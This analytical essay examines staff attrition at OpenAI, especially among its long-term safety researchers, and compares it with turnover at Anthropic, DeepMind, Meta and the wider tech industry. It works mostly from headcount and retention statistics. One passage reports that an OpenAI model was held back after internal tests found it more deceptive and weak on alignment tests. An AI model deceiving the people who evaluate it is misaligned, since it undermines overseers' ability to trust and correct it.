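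The latest headcount, about 4,500, comes from a March 2026 Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarized for Fortune. The report relied on two unnamed people, who also said that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify either number and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

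| Date | Employees | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 770 | Press |
| September 2024 | About 1,700 | Press |
| Around mid-2025 | About 3,000 | Former employee |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Press, from two unnamed people |
| End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Reported plan, same two people |

Growing from 770 to 4,500 staff in 28 months means doubling about every 11 months. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* repeats a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach 8,000. That is roughly 3,500 extra staff divided by the 285 days then left in the year, so it excludes hires to replace people who leave.

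OpenAI may have hired more slowly than planned. The Information also reported a total of roughly 4,500 people in July, when adding 12 a day would have brought the total to about 5,700. But The Information may have reused the March figure, in which case the true total was already higher.

### What growth does to an attrition rate

Orthonormal's September 2024 tally has 56 leavers, or 7.3% of the original 770 employees. Dividing 56 by the 1,700 people who worked at OpenAI by then gives 3.3%, and dividing it by a headcount of 4,500 gives 1.2%. The rate falls because the larger totals include people who joined later and could not have been among the 56, not because more of the original employees stayed.

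Companies often calculate attrition by dividing the number of leavers by the average of the starting and final headcounts. Here that average is 1,235, which gives a rate of 4.5%. This shortcut is reasonable when the leavers include new hires who have already quit, but orthonormal's tally excludes those hires.

Growth can distort the ratio between the two rates even more than it distorts the rates themselves. Of the original staff, 14 of 30 AGI safety staff left (47%), as did 42 of the 740 others (5.7%), a ratio of about 8. Dividing the same departures by the 2024 headcounts gives 14 ÷ 16, or 88%, and 42 ÷ 1,684, or 2.5%, a ratio of 35. The first rate is too high because the AGI safety group had shrunk, and the second is too low because the rest of the company had more than doubled.

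Following the original staff avoids this mistake, but they make up a shrinking share of the company. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would have been only 17% of the 4,500 employees in March 2026. We can't use their departures to estimate how often everyone else leaves, including recent hires such as Korbak and Balesni. Measuring attrition in 2026 would require a new staff list, and there has been no second open letter to provide one.

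### Why AGI safety staff became a smaller share of the company

The 30 AGI safety staff in Kokotajlo's estimate were 3.9% of the 770 people at OpenAI in November 2023. The 16 who remained by August 2024 were 0.9% of a company of about 1,700. The share fell by about three-quarters. On a logarithmic scale, about 56% of that fall came from the company's growth and 44% from the smaller team.

The team's share of the company's staff fell by a factor of 1.9 because the team shrank (30 ÷ 16) and by another factor of 2.2 because the company grew (1,700 ÷ 770). Taking logarithms so that the two effects can be added gives 0.63 for the team and 0.79 for the company, so company growth accounts for 56% of the total of 1.42.

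In percentage points, the answer would depend on which change is calculated first. If the company grows before the team shrinks, growth accounts for 72% of the fall, but in the opposite order it accounts for only 38%. Neither order is right, since both changes happened over the same months. The logarithmic split gives the same answer in either order.

The split is approximate because Kokotajlo rounded his numbers. If the team went from 28 people to 18, growth accounts for 64% of the fall, and if it went from 32 to 14, growth accounts for 49%. It is also unclear whether his figure of 16 included anyone hired during 2024. If he left out five new hires, the team had 21 members and growth accounts for 69%.

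If nobody had left, the 30 AGI safety staff would still have dropped to 1.8% of the company. To keep its original share, the group would have needed 66 members by September 2024, so OpenAI would have had to hire 36 more. A group's share depends on whom the company hires as well as who leaves, so a falling share isn't a reliable measure of attrition.

### Did new staff make up the loss?

Kokotajlo put OpenAI's safety staff at about 30 people before the exits of 2024 and 16 that August. Weng gave a figure of over 80 in November 2024, and Kolter counted about 200 in May 2026. Only Kokotajlo's two figures describe the same group, so the four together don't show a collapse followed by a strong recovery. OpenAI did not hire 64 people between August and November 2024. Weng's 80 worked in a different team, most of which presumably already existed in August.

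Safety staff's shares of the company, 3.9% (30 of 770) and 4.4% (200 of 4,500), don't establish a full recovery, because Kolter's 200 include the people who write the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave.

If 30 of the 200 (15%) worked on long-term risk, they would make up for the departures and restore the group's original size, which seems quite possible. Restoring the group's original share of the company would take about 175 people, or 88% of the 200. That seems very unlikely, since several of the teams Kolter listed have other purposes, such as building guardrails or carrying out investigations.

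There is some evidence that other staff took over the work. According to Kolter's testimony in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, they do some of the dissolved teams' research. The handover from AGI Readiness to Achiam also seems to have been orderly. Obsolete reported that when Brundage left, he said he was excited to see OpenAI "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes".

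New OpenAI employees may already have years of experience doing similar work elsewhere. The leading labs hire from the same small pool of researchers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

OpenAI has also continued to test new models. In September 2026 it called off the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Jain, who had taken over Safety Systems that summer, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. That decision would be hard to explain if OpenAI had lost the ability to test its models.

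Checking a model before release is different from Superalignment's job, which was to work out years ahead how to control much more capable systems. Kolter said that other teams do some of its old research, but he didn't say how much.

Some of the work also changed hands more than once, since OpenAI later disbanded Achiam's team too. With each move, OpenAI risked losing people as well as projects. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she left at the end of 2024, after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported. The order of events doesn't prove that the closures made her leave, but her departure means we can't assume that all reassigned staff stayed.

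OpenAI's hiring plans don't suggest that it was prioritizing long-term safety research. Most of the 3,500 new employees were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to The Indian Express, and the company was also recruiting specialists to help businesses use its tools. Some of the research hires could be safety researchers, especially since OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026. For scale, Axios reported that OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple employees, twice Kolter's total for safety.

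Fortune reported, as Obsolete noted, that Superalignment never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it in July 2023. The loss may therefore have been smaller than that promise suggests.

OpenAI has probably added as many people to safety work as it lost, and it still seems able to test models before release. There is much less evidence that it rebuilt a group whose main job is long-term research. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many people spend most of their time on such research.

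### How new most employees are

A company can fill a departing employee's position faster than it can replace their experience. Robinson wrote in his essay on leaving that three and a half years at OpenAI had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Growth alone could explain that, even without heavy turnover. Robinson joined in the first half of 2023, so everyone who had been there longer was already on the staff that November. If about 10% of the 770 employees at OpenAI in November 2023 left each year, about 580 would still have been there in July 2026, or 13% of a company of 4,500. If all 770 had stayed, they would have made up 17%. Either way, Robinson would have been there longer than at least four in five of his colleagues.

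A workforce this new can still be a problem when someone like Robinson leaves. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models (the most capable models at the time) and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His successor can read the reports, but few colleagues may remember the arguments behind the earlier ones.

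Obsolete found that even fewer people remained from OpenAI's early years. It checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage had co-written. Of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, only five were still there in October 2024. That is an attrition rate of 83%, or about 30% a year assuming a five-year period. Later hiring can't distort this rate because the list of authors was fixed at publication.

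The 29 weren't typical employees, though. They were Brundage's co-authors, and they included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left to start Anthropic. Some people may also appear on the list more than once. Obsolete itself warned against reading too much into the result, because five years is a very long time at a startup.

Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage had worked at OpenAI for a combined total of almost 24 years when they left. Three researchers hired to replace them in January 2025 would have had a combined total of just over five years there by October 2026. To hire someone who already knows which safety ideas OpenAI tried in 2021 and why it dropped them, the company would have to bring back someone who was there. The new researchers might still be better at research, and some of what the three men knew is surely out of date.

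### Lilian Weng's return

OpenAI reportedly did bring back one such person, Weng, who led Safety Systems until November 2024 and later cofounded Thinking Machines with Murati. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving the startup because being a cofounder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. According to Axios, The Information soon reported that OpenAI was rehiring her. She would work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

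If the report is right, OpenAI regained Weng's years of experience at the company, but she did not return to her old post, which OpenAI gave to Jain that month. It is unclear whether her new work counts as safety work, because OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as one of the dangers its safety staff should assess, but someone who works on it could equally be trying to speed it up.

Weng's return also complicates any later check on the staff of November 2023. Someone who looked up those employees in late 2026 would find her and Zoph, who also came back, at OpenAI and might conclude that neither had ever left. A follow-up should therefore record the date each person first left, list returns separately, and note what each returner does, because Weng could be back at OpenAI without having rejoined its safety staff.

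## Turnover at other AI labs and in the technology industry

By orthonormal's provisional count, about half of OpenAI's long-term risk researchers left in the year after the November 2023 letter, compared with about 10% of everyone else. Whether either figure is unusual depends on how often people leave similar companies.

### How long new hires stay

The most quoted comparison comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose data platform tracks more than 650 million people. It used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each company's new hires who were still there at the end of their second year. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023.

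| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The yearly rates are conversions that assume people left at a steady pace. Over two years, OpenAI lost a third of these hires and Anthropic lost a fifth, so OpenAI's two-year rate was about 1.7 times Anthropic's.

Meta is the least useful comparison. Its AI division has no separate company page on LinkedIn, so SignalFire used data for all of Meta's employees, including advertising sales staff.

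Anthropic's 80% retention figure is probably based on few people. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gave its headcount as 85 at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. If SignalFire's Anthropic cohort had about 120 people, the 95% interval would run from 73% to 87%. That range includes DeepMind's 78% but not OpenAI's 67%, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind could easily be chance, while OpenAI's lower retention is probably real. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

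DeepMind's 78% may also be too high because the lab reportedly bars some AI researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months while still paying them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Someone who resigned after 18 months might therefore still appear on LinkedIn as a DeepMind employee at the two-year mark.

Nolan also described the 80% as the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years", which would be a different measure because it would count someone who started last week as retained. SignalFire's own wording shows that it followed people to the end of their second year.

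SignalFire has a commercial interest in the subject. It invests in AI companies, uses the same data to help them recruit, and later published lessons for startups from Anthropic's retention. It doesn't list any of the four companies among its notable investments, so I'd worry more about it seeking striking headlines than favouring one lab.

### Why OpenAI's rate looks so different from 7%

SignalFire's turnover figure of 18% a year is more than double the roughly 7% implied by Live Data's check of the people who signed the November 2023 letter. Including non-signers and later departures narrows the gap. If the two teams in orthonormal's fuller check had about 50 members, then about 25 of them left, along with about 72 of the other 720 employees. That is 97 of 770, or 13%, which leaves a difference of five percentage points to explain.

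One possible explanation is that new hires leave more often than established staff. SignalFire followed people through their first two years, whereas the November 2023 list included people who had been at OpenAI since it was founded. But most people on that list were new too. Pasricha reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined in the previous nine months or so.

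If those 395 people left at 18% a year, OpenAI would have lost about 72 of them by November 2024. The other 25 leavers would have come from the 375 longer-serving staff, a rate of about 7%. That is possible but seems low for a group that included many of the leaders who left. The same explanation doesn't fit Live Data's figure. At 18% a year, about 55 of the newer staff among the 702 signers would have left in ten months, but Live Data found only 41 departures among all the signers.

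The two sources also cover different years. Some people in SignalFire's cohort joined almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and others didn't complete their second year until early 2025. By then Mira Murati's startup had recruited 20 people from OpenAI, according to a Reuters report cited by Nolan. If OpenAI lost more people before November 2023 or after November 2024 than in the year between, SignalFire's rate would be higher than orthonormal's even if both were correct. Outsiders can't test this because SignalFire published one figure per company rather than a figure for each year of hiring.

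Errors in LinkedIn profiles could push the figures in either direction:

- Outdated profiles, which probably affected Live Data more than SignalFire, make leavers look as if they stayed. Jackson mentions two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta and had changed neither of their profiles.
- Interns, contractors and people who wrongly list OpenAI as an employer look like hires who soon left. SignalFire's notes on its method don't mention removing them. If they made up 10% of its OpenAI cohort and all of them had gone within two years, the retention rate for ordinary employees would be 74%, which is 14% attrition a year.

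The second error alone could account for most of the gap. Someone with SignalFire's data could test this by dropping everyone who stayed less than six months and checking how much each company's rate changes. The November 2023 letter mostly doesn't have this problem, because nearly everyone who signed it actually worked at OpenAI.

Money may have kept people at OpenAI too. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so someone who wants to leave has a reason to wait for the next one. Nolan reported that OpenAI had offered some researchers more than $2 million in bonuses, and $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop them joining Ilya Sutskever's new company. Axios found in 2026 that some researchers wanted equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible stock market listing. If people delayed leaving until they could sell shares,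 exits should jump just after each sale. Testing that would require monthly exit counts, but the published counts give only totals.

The losses among OpenAI's AGI safety staff still look unusual. If OpenAI's true turnover rate was as high as 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 left in less than a year. If people left independently at the 18% rate, the chance of losing 14 or more would be roughly 1 in 3,000. Departures probably weren't independent, so the real chance is higher, but OpenAI's general turnover remains a poor explanation for the losses.

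### Hires per leaver

Another measure of turnover is the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves. The data firm Zeki calculated this ratio from public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and gave its results to Fortune for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Mint published similar ratios from SignalFire a year earlier, in *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

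| Company | Zeki: research and advanced engineering | SignalFire: engineers, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (all of Google) |

The ratio of hires to departures depends on hiring as much as on leaving, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that employees are loyal. If two labs each have 1,000 employees and lose 100 of them in a year, both have an attrition rate of 10%. But if one hires 200 people that year and the other hires 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10.

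DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen by more than 80%, from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. This could mean that far more people are leaving, or that departures have held steady while hiring has dropped, for example from 60 people to ten for every five who leave. The ratio alone can't show which, though the recent run of well-known departures suggests that more people are also leaving.

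Semafor confused retention with the ratio of hires to departures. Its headline credited Meta with the best retention in Big Tech because two engineers had joined for each one who left. In SignalFire's study of retention, Meta had the lowest figure of the four companies.

With a growth rate, one can work back to a rough number of leavers. A company's growth is its hires minus its leavers, so:

leavers as a share of starting staff = growth rate ÷ (hires per leaver − 1)

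Zeki put the yearly growth of research and engineering staff at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. These figures imply that departures over the year equalled 21% of starting headcount at OpenAI (97% ÷ 4.7) and 7% at Anthropic (152% ÷ 21). Those shares are too high as attrition rates, because some of the leavers will have joined during the year. As a share of average headcount over the year, departures were 14% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic.

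These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. If OpenAI's research staff grew by only 60% in 2025, the 21% would fall to 13%. Still, the estimates for OpenAI are close to SignalFire's 18% and well above those for Anthropic.

With SignalFire's ratios, the same formula would mean that 82% of OpenAI's staff left in a year, which is absurd. So Zeki's growth rates and SignalFire's ratios can't describe the same people, and any quoted figure for "hires per leaver" needs to name its source. The mismatch may be partly because Zeki counted research scientists and left out managers, while SignalFire counted engineers.

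### Research teams that broke up elsewhere

The fairest comparison for OpenAI's safety researchers is with its other AI researchers, but nobody has published a departure rate for that group. Departures among researchers who wrote well-known papers at other companies are a partial substitute.

DeepMind's 2021 AlphaFold2 paper, which described a system for predicting the structure of proteins, had 29 authors. By August 2026, 13 of them had left the lab, according to Zeki. That is 45% in about five years, or 11% a year. Obsolete's check of OpenAI papers also covered 29 authors over about five years, and 24 of them had left, or 30% a year.

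Meta had higher attrition than either. Jackson reported that only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's language model, still worked at the company in August 2025. That is a loss of 79% in about two and a half years, or 46% a year. The Llama researchers had no special safety role, yet they left about as fast as OpenAI's AGI safety staff did in 2024.

This is the best evidence I've seen that a lab can lose half a research team in a year for reasons unrelated to safety. However, journalists mention the Llama paper because so many of its authors have left, and its fame also makes them easy for recruiters to find. A fair comparison would follow all the authors on every large paper that Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2023, and the average share who left would surely be lower than 46%.

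DeepMind's AlphaFold team also lost researchers to reassignment and departures, as Superalignment did. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold paper to other projects over the previous year. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his colleagues soon followed. Since the AlphaFold team works on proteins, the similar sequence at OpenAI may have had little to do with safety.

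### Ordinary turnover in technology

At large technology companies, engineers leave less often than most of their colleagues. SignalFire (2026) looked at 12 of these companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Meta, and found attrition of about 9% for engineers and about 13% for sales and design staff. These appear to be yearly rates, though SignalFire doesn't say so explicitly.

By that standard, the 10% attrition that orthonormal found for OpenAI's other staff is normal. If salespeople and designers also left OpenAI at higher rates than engineers, including them in "everyone else" would raise that group's attrition rate and make the gap with safety staff look smaller than if safety staff were compared only with engineers.

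OpenAI's researchers may not follow the pattern, since few engineers at Microsoft get offers worth millions of dollars from a rival. The Zeki figures suggest annual turnover of roughly 14% to 21% for OpenAI's technical staff. If researchers outside safety left at 20% a year, the rate ratio for the long-term risk teams would be 2.5 instead of 5. If they left at 9%, the typical rate for engineers in large companies, the ratio would be 5.6. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the missing rate for other researchers, but that rate would have to be about 50% a year to eliminate the gap.

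Official statistics are harder to use here. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separations (everyone who leaves a job) and quits for the information sector. This is probably the right sector to use, because it includes software publishers and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the industry code for packaged software. But the sector also includes film studios, broadcasters and phone companies.

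The bureau also counts recent hires who leave, which a cohort doesn't, so official rates tend to be higher than cohort rates. Comparing an official rate with orthonormal's 10% would therefore make OpenAI look unusually good at keeping people. A fairer comparison would use a count of everyone who left OpenAI in a year, including recent hires, but only OpenAI has that count.

### Executives

Brockman argued to CNBC in August 2026 that OpenAI's executive exits are merely more closely watched, according to *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (정, 2026). That argument is hard to test without a yearly departure rate for executives at fast-growing companies of similar size. The data on AI labs doesn't provide one, because Zeki leaves out managers and executives, and SignalFire's retention study doesn't separate people by rank.

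Seven of the nine people who held the safety and executive posts compared earlier left OpenAI within about a year of the end of 2023. If leaders elsewhere leave at a rate of 20% a year, we would expect about two of nine to leave in a year, and the chance of seven or more leaving would be about 0.03%. The normal rate would have to be about 45% a year for that chance to reach 5%.

I doubt that nearly half of executives at comparable companies leave every year. But the calculation treats the exits as independent, and two of the seven people announced theirs on the same day. It also covers 2024, when OpenAI was recovering from a boardroom fight, whereas Brockman was talking about 2026. He could be right about the later departures even if the earlier ones were unusual.

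Other labs have also lost leaders. In August 2026 DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chairman, Nolan reported. Axios counted four co-founders who had left Murati's Thinking Machines within a year, and noted that Meta had hired away the chief executive of Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. These examples support Brockman's view that such exits are common in the industry, but they leave out everyone who stayed, as do the lists of OpenAI's departures.

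Anthropic may be an exception. Its registration statement, filed in October 2026, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. It also shows that they and five other co-founders jointly control just over half the votes on most matters, though co-founders can hold votes without working at the company. If all seven still work there, Anthropic has kept every founder for five years, while OpenAI lost three of its six remaining founders in nine months.

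### Safety staff at other labs

There doesn't seem to be a public attrition rate for safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) says the departures have spread from OpenAI to competitors such as Anthropic, but gives no rate. So nobody can yet tell whether safety staff generally leave AI labs faster than other employees or whether OpenAI is unusual.

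If safety researchers at DeepMind also left at several times the rate of their colleagues, the gap at OpenAI might be due to something about the work, such as the pull of nonprofits and universities. Otherwise, something about OpenAI would be a better explanation.

Movement between the labs makes a single industry-wide rate hard to interpret. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Some of that difference may be due to size, because OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many employees as Anthropic in late 2023. Safety staff have also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, including Jan Leike and John Schulman. A SignalFire partner quoted by Mint said that Anthropic's outspokenness about safety helps it recruit. If that attraction is strong, OpenAI's safety attrition would be high and Anthropic's low partly because of the same people, and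 an average of the two rates would not represent either company.

Anthropic is also poorly suited to orthonormal's comparison. It presents safety as the purpose of the whole company, so an engineer outside its safety teams may have joined for much the same reasons as a safety researcher. A ratio near 1 might only mean that the two groups are alike. DeepMind would be a better test because it is larger and has many researchers working on science and commercial products. The names on its 2023 safety papers could serve as a starting list of safety staff, and the names on its other papers from that year could serve as the comparison group.
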